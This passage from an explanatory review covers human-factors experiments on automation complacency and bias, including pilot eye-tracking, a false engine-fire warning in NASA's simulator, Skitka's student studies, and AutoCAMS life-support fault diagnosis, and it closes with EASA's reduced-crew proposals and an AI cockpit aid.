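The objection undermines part of the 1993 conclusion. A low detection rate does not by itself show that the constant group looked too seldom, and the experimenters counted key presses, not looks. But the rarity of failures cannot explain why the constant group did worse than the varying one, because the two halves of the constant group together averaged four and a half faults to catch per block, the same as the varying group. The varying group also did no worse with the joystick or the fuel, so its extra detections did not measurably harm its other work. The constant group could probably have looked more often without doing worse on those tasks. Whether it should have done so depends on how much a missed fault mattered, which the experimenters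 had not specified.

*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* is an attempt to fill that gap with a mathematical model of how best to divide attention in a simulation of this kind. The best checking rate in the model was the same however reliable the automation was, which seems to contradict the example above. The two can be reconciled if faults can be caught only for a limited time, as in the 1993 simulation, where they disappeared after ten seconds. Looking every ten seconds would catch all of them, and looking half as often would catch half. If checking is worth the attention it takes, the best interval is ten seconds, whether the computer misses two faults or seven.

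When the model's developers applied it to earlier experimental data, they found that people with constant, highly reliable automation were less efficient monitors, which fits the 1993 finding. These people also became more efficient over time, which is hard to explain by complacency, because complacency should increase with experience.

Evidence from airline pilots also suggests that not every gap in attention should be treated as a lapse. *Analysis of Pilot Monitoring Skills and a Review of Training Effectiveness* (Mumaw, Billman and Feary, 2020) describes a 2017 experiment by Dehais and colleagues in which 12 crews flew an approach and then unexpectedly had to abandon the landing. Some pilots went more than 30 seconds without looking at one of the main flight indications, but the researchers found no overall harm to their performance. On the Amsterdam approach, however, the crew had less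 than 30 seconds to respond.

### Pilots who looked at the wrong mode

Counting how often people look at a display assumes that they take in what it shows. Sarter, Mumaw and Wickens (2007) tested this assumption with 20 airline pilots, ten captains and ten first officers, who all flew the Boeing 747-400. Each pilot flew a simulated 747-400 from San Francisco to Los Angeles, using real airline checklists and procedures. An experimenter filled the other pilot's seat, so no colleague could catch what the pilot missed. Mumaw's *What's it doing now?* (2000) described this design when the analysis was just beginning.

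Three times during the flight, the experimenters made the mode annunciator show a mode that was wrong for that phase and left it there for several minutes. The eye-tracker recorded 11 pilots looking at the first false mode and ten looking at each of the other two. Mumaw and colleagues report that a pilot called out the error in one of those 31 cases.

A fourth trap used a real mode, "VNAV ALT", which holds the present altitude. The simulated aircraft was cruising in this mode and would not start down at the planned point unless the pilot changed it to "VNAV PTH", which follows the planned path. Four of the 20 pilots made sure the mode was changed in time. Nine others looked at "VNAV ALT" during the cruise but did nothing about it. The remaining seven either never looked at it or looked while the eye-tracker had lost their gaze.

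These nine pilots cannot have been complacent in the sense of never checking. But the eye-tracker could not show why their checks failed. A pilot may look at a word while thinking about something else, or may read it correctly and not know what it implies. Mumaw and Billman consider both explanations possible for the descent, and many of the pilots were surprised when the aircraft stayed level, because they did not understand why it had. If the trouble was ignorance of the mode, then looking more often would not have helped. (People can also look at the right reading without taking it in when they are diagnosing a fault with a computer's help.)

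After a mode change, pilots did not look at the new mode on the display for at least 20 seconds in 31% to 40% of cases. This happened most often with changes that the aircraft made by itself and that pilots had less reason to expect, which are the changes they most need to notice. Even when pilots had selected the new mode themselves, they failed to confirm it on the display about a third of the time.

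Mode callouts do not reliably prevent this. In an experiment by Björklund and colleagues, published in 2006 and also described by Mumaw and colleagues, six crews each flew a simulated Boeing 737 between Amsterdam and London twice. The aircraft changed mode 521 times and the pilots made 146 callouts. The pilot had looked at the annunciator first in only 32 of those. In the other 114, the pilot announced the mode before checking it, presumably because they knew which button someone had pressed or what the aircraft should do next. A callout based on expectation sounds the same as one based on reading the display, and if the expectation is wrong, the callout may even discourage the other pilot from looking.

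The second pilot also adds less because the two pilots mostly shift their attention together. In a 2017 study of 17 crews flying 737 approaches, Jarvis found that when the autopilot was on, the pilot flying looked less at the aircraft's attitude and more at the navigation display. The pilot monitoring made the same shift, so the two left the same things unwatched instead of dividing the instruments between them.

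Whether pilots notice an error also depends on what they expect to see. After interviewing ten very experienced airline pilots, Mumaw and colleagues concluded that monitoring means comparing an indication with an expected value, and that scanning the instruments in a fixed order is not enough. They give the example of a pilot who sets the altimeter's air pressure to 30.22 inches when it should be 29.22. The aircraft is then 1,000 feet lower than the altimeter shows, but nothing on the instrument looks wrong, so a pilot could check it every ten seconds and never find the mistake. A pilot who has followed the weather reports during the flight may notice that 30.22 is too high, because they know roughly what the pressure should be.

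### Flying by hand, and hands on the column

Earlier experiments gave mixed results on whether people notice trouble sooner when they fly than when they watch a machine fly. In simple laboratory tracking tasks, people who were steering noticed a change in the controls faster than people who only watched. But in simulated jets, pilots who were watching the autopilot noticed some deviations from the flight path faster than pilots who were flying, possibly because flying took up so much attention.

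*Pilot problem detection during manual and automated flight* (Van Den Eijkel, Landman and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 professional pilots in a moving simulator at Delft University of Technology. The pilots flew a simulated Piper Seneca, a small aircraft with two propellers. To keep them from expecting failures, the experimenters said they were testing how realistic the simulation was, and mixed in other flights. Each pilot faced two slowly developing problems, once while flying by hand and once with the autopilot on.

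In one failure, the left engine lost all its power over a minute. The autopilot turned the control column to the right to keep the aircraft on its heading, which hid part of the effect, but an engine gauge began to drop at once. In the other, ice gradually made the elevator, the tail surface that raises and lowers the nose, less effective, and no display showed any sign of the ice. The nose tended to rise, and the autopilot held it down by moving the column slowly forward until it reached its limit after 92 seconds.

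| Problem | Control | Average time to notice | Most common first clue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engine failure | Autopilot | 20.4 seconds | Engine gauge (13 of 20 pilots) |
| Engine failure | By hand | 20.8 seconds | Motion of the aircraft (13 of 20) |
| Icing | Autopilot | 77.7 seconds | Movement of the column (12 of 20) |
| Icing | By hand | 69.8 seconds | Nose tending to rise (all 20) |

Flying by hand made no difference to the average time for the engine failure, but it changed how the pilots noticed the failure. Those on autopilot mostly read the gauge, while those flying by hand mostly felt the aircraft roll and turn. Van Den Eijkel and colleagues suggest that the autopilot freed the pilots to look at secondary instruments. That agrees with another experiment in the 1992 report, where people watched the gauges better when a computer did the joystick or fuel task for them, although the benefit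 faded with practice.

Without a gauge to read, the pilots noticed the ice about eight seconds sooner when flying by hand than on autopilot. The statistical evidence for this difference is weak (p = 0.058, just above the usual threshold of 0.05). More strikingly, eight pilots on autopilot noticed only when the aircraft began to stall, compared with two flying by hand. Those two had apparently been correcting for the rising nose without realising it. Flying by hand gives a pilot the feel of the aircraft, but a skilled pilot can compensate for a problem so smoothly that they don't notice it.

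The largest difference was among the pilots on autopilot. The 13 who kept their hands on the column noticed the ice an average of 23 seconds earlier than the seven who did not. Only two of the 13 learned of the ice only when the plane stalled, compared with six of the seven. This effect is larger than that of flying by hand and very unlikely to have arisen by chance. But the pilots chose where to put their hands, so the 13 may also have been more careful in other ways. An experiment that told half the pilots to hold the column would show whether holding it makes the difference.

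In the engine failure, 13 pilots again had their hands on the column while the autopilot turned it, but none said its movement first alerted them. They may have seen the gauge first. The pilots were in an unfamiliar aircraft and probably more alert than on an ordinary working day. An airliner would also have sounded or displayed an alert for problems like these.

Even so, the icing result is a reason to want a column that moves with the autopilot, so that pilots can see its corrections or feel them without looking. Some of the pilots said their employers already recommend keeping hands near the controls below 10,000 feet. That habit is much less useful in newer aircraft with electronic controls that stay still while the autopilot flies, because a pilot holding the stick can't feel what the autopilot is doing.

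## The false engine-fire warning in NASA's flight simulator

The pilots in those experiments had to notice problems that the computer had not flagged. In the 1990s, the psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka, with their colleagues Heers and Burdick, tested the reverse case. They had professional pilots fly a simulator at NASA's Ames Research Center in California, and during the flight the alerting display showed a false engine-fire warning.

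The pilots were used to cockpits with computer-driven screens in place of most dials. According to the trade publication Aviation Today, they flew from Los Angeles to San Francisco in the simulator with displays very similar to those of a Boeing 747-400. Before the flight, the experimenters reminded them that five other indicators could show an engine fire. Nearly all of them still shut the engine down when the false fire warning appeared. On a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots said that the warning message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running.

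Following the false message was a commission error. The pilots could also make omission errors during the flights. At certain points the automation failed to properly carry out an instruction, such as a change of altitude or heading, and gave no warning, so the pilots had to find the failure on their other displays.

### Whether the shutdown was unreasonable

A pilot may be right to act on a fire message that could be false, because a fire can destroy an aircraft and an airliner can fly with one engine shut down. Suppose, for illustration, that ignoring a real fire is nine times as bad as shutting down a healthy engine. A pilot with no other information should then shut the engine down whenever the chance of a fire is above 10%.

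The pilots also had five other indicators to check. Suppose that nine in ten such messages are true, and that a real fire would leave all five indicators normal only once in a thousand times. A pilot who found all five normal should then lower the estimated chance of a fire from 90% to about 1% and leave the engine running. This assumes that the indicators don't share a sensor with the message. The pilots' real mistake was to act without checking the indicators, and their questionnaire answers support that reading.

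The pilots were probably quicker to act than they would have been on a real flight. Airlines use simulators largely to practise emergencies, so pilots expect them there, and a needless shutdown in a simulator endangers nobody. The experiment also had no group of pilots who faced the same situation without the computer's message. Aviation Today mentions another simulator experiment that did compare groups. An engine was shut down by 75% of the crews whose equipment automatically sensed the aircraft's condition, compared with 25% of those who used a paper checklist. This was probably a 1992 experiment by Mosier, Palmer and Degani in which crews had to decide which of two damaged engines was worse.

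### Remembering signs that were never there

When the pilots in the false-fire experiment explained their decisions, they tended to remember signs of fire the simulator had never shown. The researchers called this "phantom memory". A pilot knows what usually accompanies an engine fire, and may later fill in the missing details without realising it. These pilots were also explaining why they had just shut down an engine, which gave them a motive to remember good reasons for doing so.

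Whichever explanation is right, a pilot's memory is poor evidence of what that pilot checked. Accident investigators often have to ask the survivors anyway, because flight recorders don't capture where anyone was looking. A pilot who wrongly remembers checking also has no reason to check more carefully next time.

### The pilots who did check

Mosier and her colleagues expected pilots to check more if they knew they would have to answer for their performance, so they told some of the pilots that they would. This made no significant difference. When the researchers reanalyzed the results, however, they found that pilots who reported feeling accountable for their performance and for how they worked with the automation, regardless of what they had been told, were significantly more likely to check the automation against other information and made fewer errors.

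An airline can't do much with this finding. The researchers looked for the pattern after the experiment had ended, and the pilots reported their own attitudes. A sense of accountability may lead pilots to check, but having just checked carefully may also make pilots more likely to describe themselves as accountable. The researchers' deliberate attempt to make pilots feel accountable is a better test, and that attempt failed.

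### Students with and without a computer's help

A pilot might overlook a wrong altitude with or without automation, so the missed failures alone don't show whether automation was the cause. Skitka's final report to NASA, *Automation*, describes an experiment with 80 students that could settle this, since half of them had no automated help. Each student flew eight short flights on a personal computer, using a joystick to keep a symbol lined up with a moving target, which took most of their attention. They also had to press a button whenever their aircraft passed a coloured marker on a map or a gauge moved into its red zone. A gauge they missed returned to normal after ten seconds.

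For 40 of the students, an automated aid announced these events and gave instructions for responding. Out of 100 events, it failed to announce six and gave the wrong instruction for another six. The experimenters had told the students that the aid could fail in both ways, but that the gauges and the map were always right. A student who checked the gauges and map could catch all of the aid's mistakes.

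| Average per student | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Missed, of the 6 events the aid did not announce | 2.44 | 0.18 |
| Wrong instructions followed, of 6 | 3.92 | – |
| Correct responses to the other 88 events | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| Correct responses to all 100 events | 88.67 | 83.68 |

The students without the aid noticed nearly all of the six unannounced events, so the events can't have been hard to see. Those with the aid missed two in five, and there was no significant difference in how well the two groups steered with the joystick. This is strong evidence that the aid caused most of the misses. Students with the aid made commission errors even more often. Only one of them followed none of the six wrong instructions, and nearly a quarter followed all six.

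Students with the aid still gave more correct responses overall than students without it. They gained about 11 correct responses on the 88 events the aid handled properly and lost about six on the 12 it got wrong. If they had kept behaving the same way, the aid would have produced no net gain once it was wrong on about one event in five. That figure is rough, partly because Skitka scored the unannounced events leniently, counting any button press as noticing. It also treats all events as equally important, but in an aircraft one needless engine shutdown could outweigh many correct button presses.

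The published version of the study gives a less favourable impression of the aid. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick wrote in the abstract of *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999) that people without the aid outperformed those who had it. That is true of the events the aid got wrong, but the totals in Skitka's report show that people with the aid did better overall.

Skitka also made a mistake in her report's discussion, where she wrote that students with the aid were 65% accurate on the six unannounced events. They missed an average of 2.44, so their accuracy was 59%. The 65% is almost certainly the share of wrong instructions that students followed, since they followed an average of 3.92 out of six. Aviation Today's article on the published study gives 65% as that share, and puts the misses at 41% with the aid and 3% without it.

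### Low trust and high reliance

The students relied on the aid even though they underestimated its reliability. It announced 94% of events, and 94% of its instructions were correct, but on average the students estimated these figures at about 81% and 82%. A designer who saw only the questionnaires might have worried that people would ignore the aid.

Skitka's report contradicts itself on how these opinions related to the errors. In the text, she wrote that the students who thought the aid most reliable made the fewest errors, which would be surprising. But her table of correlations shows that the more often students thought the aid had given a wrong instruction, the fewer omission errors (r = -0.35) and commission errors (r = -0.44) they made. The table is more likely to be right, because the students had estimated how often the aid failed, and it would be easy to misread a negative correlation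 with failure as one with reliability.

Both kinds of error were more closely related to how much the students felt the aid let them hand over responsibility for the gauges and the map, with correlations of 0.44 for omission errors and 0.66 for commission errors. Aviation Today compared this to "social loafing", the tendency of people to put in less effort when they share a task with others. Skitka told the magazine that people like to take short cuts, but the effort the students reported was not significantly related to either kind of error. The students answered these questions after the flights, so the correlations can't establish whether handing over responsibility caused the errors.

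### Not looking, or looking and disbelieving

A person who follows a wrong instruction from a computer may never have looked at the gauge that contradicts it, or may have looked and decided that the computer was more likely to be right. The remedy depends on which happened, because a more prominent gauge would help only in the first case.

Skitka tried to find out by giving 70 other students a written scenario that included the readings from both sources. They were to imagine hearing a bang in flight and smelling smoke. The computer reported that engine 1 was on fire and recommended shutting it down, while the gauges showed that engine 1 was normal and engine 2 was failing. Each student chose which engine to shut down in 18 versions of the scenario, which varied the stated reliability of the computer and of the gauges, and the distance to the nearest airport.

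The students generally sided with whichever source was more reliable, and as a group they showed no preference for the computer. Skitka concluded that people make commission errors mainly because they don't check other information before acting, not because they discount it.

She also noticed that individual students' average scores clustered around -0.33 and +0.33, on a scale from -1 for always following the gauges to +1 for always following the computer. Many of the students may have had only a mild preference, which affected their choices when the two sources were equally reliable, as they were in six of the 18 versions. A student who always chose the more reliable source, and settled those six ties in favour of the computer, would score exactly +0.33.

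The written scenario differs from a cockpit, where nobody states each instrument's reliability as a percentage and the pilot has to find the contradicting gauge. Skitka also pointed out that a preference for action may have caused the students' earlier commission errors, since the aid's wrong instructions told them to do something while the gauges usually implied that they should do nothing. The same could be true of the pilots who received the fire message. In the written scenario, both sources called for a shutdown and both were easy to see, so it can't by itself separate a preference for action from a failure to look.

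### A second person, an order and a prompt

Skitka's next experiment tested whether a second pilot would catch what the first one misses. Of the 144 students who took part, 48 worked alone and 96 worked in pairs. They did the same tasks with the same kind of aid, which again failed to announce six events and gave six wrong instructions. In each pair, one student steered and pressed the buttons. The other helped watch the displays while working through a sheet of multiplication problems, which stood in for a co-pilot's other duties.

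Skitka tried two other remedies at the same time. She told one group that they could check the aid's instructions against the gauges and the map, and told a second group that they had to. A third group was also told to check, and learned about omission and commission errors and how to avoid them. Half of all participants saw the word "Verify" beside every instruction from the aid.

The pairs did no better than the individuals on either kind of error. On average, participants missed 1.85 of the six unannounced events, or 31%. If two people each missed 31% of events independently, both would miss the same event about 10% of the time, so a pair would miss about 0.6 of the six. An improvement that large would very probably have shown up in an experiment of this size, but a reduction of half an event could easily have gone undetected. The second student may therefore have helped a little, but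 was much less effective than an independent check would have been.

One likely reason is that both students were waiting for the same aid to announce events, so when it failed to announce one, they both missed it. Jarvis found something similar in airline crews, whose two pilots shifted their attention together when the autopilot was on. The multiplication problems must also have kept the second student's eyes off the screen. Social loafing can also occur between people, as well as between people and computers. In a 1989 experiment that Skitka cites, people who watched for brief flashes on a screen in groups of three made more than twice as many errors as people who watched alone.

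The "Verify" prompt had no significant effect. It appeared with both correct and incorrect instructions, so it didn't show which ones needed checking, and people could soon learn to ignore it. It couldn't help with the unannounced events, because there was no instruction to attach it to.

Teaching people about the bias worked better, but only for commission errors. Students who had learned about it followed an average of 2.59 wrong instructions out of six, compared with 3.31 for those who had been told they must check and 3.84 for those who had been told they could. The difference between the last two groups was not statistically significant. None of the training reduced omission errors. An instruction from the aid gives people an occasion to remember what they have learned, whereas an event that nobody announces does not, which may be why the lesson helped with one and not the other. Even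 after the lesson, students still followed 43% of the wrong instructions. (Explaining the bias is different from letting people practise with an aid that fails, which other researchers have tried with a simulated life-support system.)

A 1998 abstract reverses this result, reporting that training reduced the students' omission errors. The abstract is probably mistaken, because Skitka's full report gives the averages and the statistical test for commission errors, and the 2000 journal article by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick matches the report.

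### Professional crews

Students doing multiplication are a poor substitute for airline crews, who train to work together and challenge each other. The researchers therefore ran a parallel experiment at NASA with two-person crews of professional pilots, published in 2001. The crews kept making both kinds of error, despite display prompts and explicit training to verify what the automation was doing. The experiment also included the false fire message, and crews again remembered signs of fire that had not been there. A colleague who confirms a pilot's account may therefore have the same false memory.

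The best predictors of a crew's performance were how well it had done on a comparison flight and how important the event was. Students pressing buttons for course credit in experiments had little reason to care about one gauge more than another, so their error rates may overstate how often pilots would miss something dangerous.

Unlike the student experiment, this one had no pilots flying alone, so the researchers could compare the crews only with the solo pilots in their earlier work. The results show that a second pilot doesn't eliminate these errors, but not how many a second pilot prevents. Of these experiments, only Skitka's directly compared one person with two, and its participants were students rather than pilots.

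### Advice and information

If people tend to act on an instruction without checking it, a designer could have the computer describe the problem and let the pilot choose what to do. Nadine Sarter and Beth Schroeder tested this idea in a 2001 study of icing. Ice on the wings or the tail can make an aircraft stall, and the right response depends on where the ice is. Pilots flew simulated approaches in icing conditions with no aid, with a display that showed information about the ice, or with a display that showed what to do about it.

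When the information was accurate, pilots stalled less often with either display than with no aid. When it was inaccurate, they did worse than with no aid. The harm was greatest with the display that gave commands, and when the icing conditions were unfamiliar. Sarter and Schroeder concluded that a display that reports the aircraft's condition may be the safer choice for high-risk work unless the aid is certain to be perfectly reliable.

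That advice has limits, because a wrong description still misled pilots, though less badly, and a pilot with seconds to act may not have time to turn a description into a decision. But a pilot who has to work out what to do from a description may notice in the process that something doesn't fit. The fire message in NASA's simulator was only a description, and pilots still went straight from it to shutting down the engine. Trained pilots have a well-practised response to engine fires, so the word "fire" may work much like a command.

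Developers are now building cockpit aids that use artificial intelligence. Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, describes FOR-DEC AI, a finalist in a competition run by the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA). It is meant to help crews organise information, compare options and identify what is uncertain. Its maker, Kairós Aeroespacial, says the pilot remains the decision-maker and the crew will be able to trace the software's reasoning.

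Leaving the decision to the pilot is a weak safeguard by itself, because the pilots who shut down a healthy engine also made the decision themselves. Reasoning that the crew can trace could help more if it leads them back to the raw data. A crew that only reads the explanation still depends on the computer, which may give a sensible explanation for a wrong conclusion based on a faulty sensor. A useful test would occasionally give pilots wrong advice and record whether they looked at the instruments that contradicted it.

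### Proposals to fly with one pilot

Regulators are now considering the value of a second pilot because manufacturers have proposed "extended minimum crew operations", in which one pilot would be alone at the controls during the cruise while the other rests. Flying the whole trip with a single pilot might follow later. EASA commissioned research into whether either arrangement could be as safe as having two pilots at the controls. The project concluded that "an equivalent level of safety" could not be sufficiently demonstrated for extended minimum crew operations with today's cockpits. Its five main areas of concern were cross-checks, fatigue, grogginess after waking, the pilot's physical needs, and detecting when a lone pilot has become incapacitated.

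In January 2025, *EASA Delays Reduced-Crew Operations Decision to 2030* (Goytia, 2025) reported that the agency had already postponed its decision from 2027. By June, when *EASA Pauses Its Single Pilot Operations Research* (AIN, 2025) covered the conclusion of the research, EASA was concentrating on a "smart cockpit" that would reduce workload and monitor the pilots' alertness. The agency says this technology must first be shown to improve safety in normal flights with two pilots.

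The North American pilots' union, ALPA, warned in its *RCO Update* (2025) that pressure for smaller crews had not ended. The International Transport Workers' Federation (ITF) joined the campaign against smaller crews in December 2026. In ITF's *Aviation workers unite to keep two pilots on every flight*, ALPA's president, Jason Ambrosi, argues that two pilots check each other's work and share the workload when things go wrong, and that either can take over if the other is incapacitated.

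The experiments give only limited support to the first part of that argument. When a computer misses a problem or gives a wrong instruction, a second person who relies on the same computer may well make the same mistake, as the students did. All three pilots at Amsterdam missed the falling airspeed. This evidence does not show that the two-pilot rule is a dependable safeguard against the computer's errors.

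These results don't show that airlines could safely remove the second pilot. The student experiment compared pairs with individuals in only one artificial arrangement, and it could have missed a modest benefit that would matter a great deal over millions of flights. It also didn't test what happens when a pilot falls ill or an emergency is too much work for one person. Removing the second pilot would make the remaining pilot more dependent on automation, which produced the errors in these experiments. A lone pilot who receives a false fire message has nobody to ask whether the other indicators agree. Having a second pilot to ask will help only if one of them looks at the indicators before answering.

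## Wrong diagnoses in a simulated spacecraft life-support system

A pilot who shuts down a healthy engine may never have looked at the instruments that showed no fire, or may have looked without taking in the readings. To tell which happened, an experimenter needs a record of what the person looked at before acting. Researchers at the Berlin Institute of Technology got such a record from a simulator that hides its most important readings until the participant clicks on them.

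AutoCAMS simulates a spacecraft's life-support system. Lorenz, Di Nocera and colleagues (2002) used an earlier version in *Automated fault-management in a simulated spaceflight micro-world*. They expected crews on long missions far from Earth to take on much more responsibility for handling faults and to need automated help. The most detailed results come from two later experiments by Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), reported in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*.

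### How the simulation works

Five subsystems control the cabin's oxygen, nitrogen, carbon dioxide, temperature and humidity. The nitrogen subsystem maintains the cabin pressure. Normally all five run by themselves, but from time to time a valve blocks, leaks or sticks open, or a sensor fails. Events then follow in this order:

1. A red master alarm comes on and a clock starts counting the seconds.
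2. The automated aid names the fault.
3. The participant can check this diagnosis by clicking on tank levels, flow meters and graphs of the last few minutes. Each reading appears for ten seconds and then disappears.
4. The participant sends a repair order for one particular fault.
5. The repair takes 60 seconds, during which the participant controls the affected subsystem by hand.

If the participant ordered the right repair, the alarm turns green. If not, it stays red, and the participant has to keep controlling the subsystem by hand until the right repair is complete. In the most automated version of the aid, the participant only confirms the diagnosis, and the aid does the rest.

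Participants also record the carbon dioxide level every minute and click on a "communication link" symbol as soon as it appears, about twice a minute. These two smaller tasks compete with the checking for their attention.

### A false diagnosis, worked through

In a simplified example, the cabin pressure is falling. Nitrogen normally flows from a tank through a valve and a flow meter into the cabin, and the aid reports a leak in the pipe beyond the meter. If the aid is right, nitrogen is passing the meter at the standard rate, but some of it escapes before it reaches the cabin. If the real fault is a partly blocked valve, less nitrogen gets through and the meter reads well below the standard rate.

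The pressure graph can't show whether the diagnosis is right, because the pressure falls in both cases. A participant who opens only the graph will see the drop they expected and may think they have checked the diagnosis. The flow meter reading exposes the false diagnosis, but a meter can also be faulty, so the participant should check the tank level too. If the tank is emptying more slowly than usual, the low flow is real, and the participant can order a repair to the valve.

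In the second Berlin experiment, a reading of this kind showed that the aid's diagnosis was wrong. The nitrogen flow would have been standard if the diagnosis had been right, but it was much lower.

### How the researchers scored checking

For each fault, Manzey and his colleagues worked out which readings a participant had to open to be certain of the diagnosis. The simplest faults required two readings, and medium ones required three or four. The hardest required two readings and two interventions, in which the participant operated a control to see how the system responded. The checking score was the share of these necessary steps a participant completed between the alarm and the first repair order. In the example above, a participant who opened the pressure graph and the flow meter but not the tank level would score 50%, because the graph was not a necessary reading.

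This score partly addresses the objection that nobody can call a person complacent without knowing how much they should have checked. In AutoCAMS, participants should check when the alarm goes off, and the way the system works determines which readings they need.

The score doesn't show whether being certain was worth the effort of checking. A participant whose aid had always been right might reasonably have skipped a reading, since a wrong repair order led to little more than extra time at the controls. But the experimenters had told participants to check every diagnosis, and for most faults the check took only a few clicks.

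### The first wrong diagnosis

Manzey's first experiment included 56 engineering students. In a session of four and a half hours, they learned to find and repair every fault by hand, and all passed a test on the procedures. The second session had five 40-minute blocks with six faults in each. Fourteen students never had the aid. The other 42 had it for the middle three blocks, after the experimenters warned them that it was highly reliable but not perfect.

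The aid diagnosed 18 faults correctly and then got one wrong, an error known as a first failure. Of the 42 students with the aid, 18 ordered the wrong repair. Without it, 13 of 14 students diagnosed the same fault correctly, so the fault can't have been very hard to identify, and the aid almost certainly caused most of the wrong repairs.

Even so, the students did better with the aid. They diagnosed nearly all of the other 18 faults correctly at the first attempt. If all 19 faults count equally, they were right about 98% of the time, compared with about 91% for students without the aid. If they had kept following wrong diagnoses at the same rate, the advantage would have disappeared once the aid was wrong about one time in five, which is close to the figure for Skitka's students and their gauges. The true limit is probably higher, because people become more careful after seeing an aid fail.

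Before the wrong diagnosis, the students opened about 93% of the necessary readings, and this figure did not fall over the three blocks. They did open fewer of the useful but nonessential readings, which was a sensible way to save effort. A supervisor could not have told from this record that more than 40% of them were about to accept a false diagnosis.

### How much the aid did

The researchers tested three versions of the aid on the 42 students to find out whether an aid that does more also leads to more errors. They describe how much an aid does by its "degree of automation", which rises as a computer takes over more of the work between gathering information and acting on it. One version only named the fault, another also listed the actions to take, and the third carried out those actions once the student had confirmed the diagnosis.

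| | Names the fault | Also lists the actions | Also carries them out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time to the correct repair order | 28.3 seconds | 28.5 seconds | 20.9 seconds |
| Average time oxygen was out of range | 142.5 seconds | 137.6 seconds | 103.1 seconds |
| Students who followed the wrong diagnosis | 6 of 14 | 7 of 14 | 5 of 14 |

All three versions of the aid gave the same diagnoses, yet the students with the most automated one identified faults more quickly, apparently because they spent less time checking. On the hardest faults, they usually opened the readings but tended to skip the interventions, perhaps because their aid had done the manual work for them everywhere else.

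The number of students who followed the wrong diagnosis didn't rise with the degree of automation, but with 14 students in each group, only a very large difference would have shown up. In Sarter and Schroeder's icing experiment, pilots did worse with inaccurate commands than with inaccurate descriptions. AutoCAMS may have been a poor test of that distinction because each fault had its own repair order, so an aid that named the fault also effectively identified which repair to order.

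In the last block, all the students worked without the aid. Those who had made the repairs themselves kept the oxygen in range better than they had in the first block, while those whose aid had made the repairs did slightly worse than in the first block. This second group had lost none of their ability to diagnose faults, which suggests that people keep the skills they continue to use but fail to develop the ones the machine takes over.

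Lorenz and his colleagues had found an advantage in the higher degree of automation. In their experiment, the aid failed completely in 10% of trials. People then identified faults faster if it had previously been carrying out the repairs as well as giving diagnoses and advice than if it had only been giving diagnoses and advice. People who didn't have to make the repairs had spent the time studying the fault, so they understood the system better when the aid stopped.

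Lorenz's most automated aid waited a fixed time and then acted unless the participant vetoed it, so participants had nothing to gain by hurrying. Manzey's students could finish sooner by confirming the diagnosis at once, and they did confirm it sooner. A fixed wait might therefore encourage checking, though it could be harmful in a real emergency. Manzey and his colleagues also warn that the time limits and strong practice effects make the earlier result hard to interpret.

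### Three routes to the same error

Of the 18 students who followed the wrong diagnosis in the first experiment, only seven had skipped a necessary reading. The other 11 had opened every reading they needed to see that the aid was wrong.

A person who opens a reading that contradicts the aid might decide that the aid is more likely to be right, which is called discounting, or might not take the reading in. Students who caught the error spent much longer on each reading when the readings contradicted the aid. Those who missed it spent no longer than they had on earlier faults, when the readings and the aid agreed. They probably hadn't noticed a conflict, although a student who saw the low value and dismissed it at once would have been just as quick.

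The second experiment, with 88 students, tested this more directly. The students practised on seven faults for about four hours and had to pass a 45-minute test on another day, according to *Misuse of automation*, an earlier account of the experiment by Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey. All the students then used the most automated aid. When the aid gave its final, wrong diagnosis, the experimenters waited for the student to accept or reject it and then stopped the simulation. They asked what the aid had diagnosed, which readings the student had opened, and how those readings compared.

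Eleven students had accepted the wrong diagnosis, and their answers and mouse clicks point to three routes to a commission error:

| Route | Students |
|---|---|
| Did not open all the necessary readings | 6 |
| Opened them all but could not correctly report what they showed | 4 |
| Opened them all, reported them correctly and still followed the aid | 1 |

Three of the four students in the middle row said that the nitrogen flow had been standard. The fourth couldn't recall how two readings compared, although the computer's log showed that the student had opened both. The one student who knew that the readings contradicted the aid gave no clear reason for following it. Only four of the 77 students who rejected the diagnosis failed to recall all the necessary readings, so poor memory alone is unlikely to explain the answers of those who accepted it.

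Manzey and his colleagues compare the middle route to inattentional blindness, in which people fail to see something they are looking straight at. They had earlier dismissed the idea that students were reading the evidence in the aid's favour, because the students were well trained and the contradiction was plain. The second experiment makes that explanation harder to dismiss, because the three students who misreported the flow all gave the value that the wrong diagnosis predicted. The diagnosis may have influenced what they saw, or what they remembered a few moments later, as happened with the pilots who remembered signs of a fire that had never been there. We can't tell which from the students' answers, because they were asked about the flow after they had made their decision.

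The proportions also vary considerably between experiments. In a 2008 study with the same simulator, about four in five of the commission errors followed incomplete checking. In all the experiments, discounting was rarely the clear cause. Skitka reached a similar conclusion from her written scenario.

Putting the flow meter permanently on the screen would help a person who doesn't open it, but not one who opens it and fails to register the value. Requiring the second person to type in the flow before seeing the aid's diagnosis might be more useful, because the diagnosis could not then influence what they expect to read. None of these experiments tested that.

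### Trust and checking after a failure

The second experiment mainly tested how a failure changes people's behaviour. Half of the 88 students received a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session. In each half, some students then received five correct diagnoses before the final wrong one, and some received 20.

| Followed the final wrong diagnosis | After 5 correct diagnoses | After 20 correct diagnoses | Total |
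|---|---|---|---|
| No earlier failure | 6 of 22 | 3 of 22 | 9 of 44 (20.4%) |
| One earlier failure | 0 of 22 | 2 of 22 | 2 of 44 (4.5%) |

Students who had already seen the aid fail were much less likely to follow its wrong diagnoses. But the difference rests on only seven people, and an exact test gives a p-value just below 0.05. The result would be weak evidence on its own, but the Berlin group's other training experiments support the same conclusion.

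A longer run of correct diagnoses did not make errors more likely. Among students with no earlier failure, those who had seen 20 correct diagnoses made fewer errors than those who had seen five, though the difference could easily be due to chance. This doesn't fit the simple idea that every success makes people a little more complacent. Most of the effect may have already built up during the practice session, when the aid was always right, or it may take far longer than two hours to appear.

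The researchers asked the students who worked through 20 correct diagnoses to rate their trust in the aid on a ten-point scale. Those who had seen no failure trusted the aid more and more over the first three blocks. When it failed, their trust dropped to slightly below where it had started. In the group that saw a failure at the start, trust fell sharply and was still low after five correct diagnoses. Their trust then rose slowly but never reached the level of the other group. A second failure lowered it again, but by less than the first.

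Manzey and his colleagues concluded that it took about 20 correct diagnoses to make up for one failure. This is an estimate, because the last rating before the second failure came after 15 correct diagnoses.

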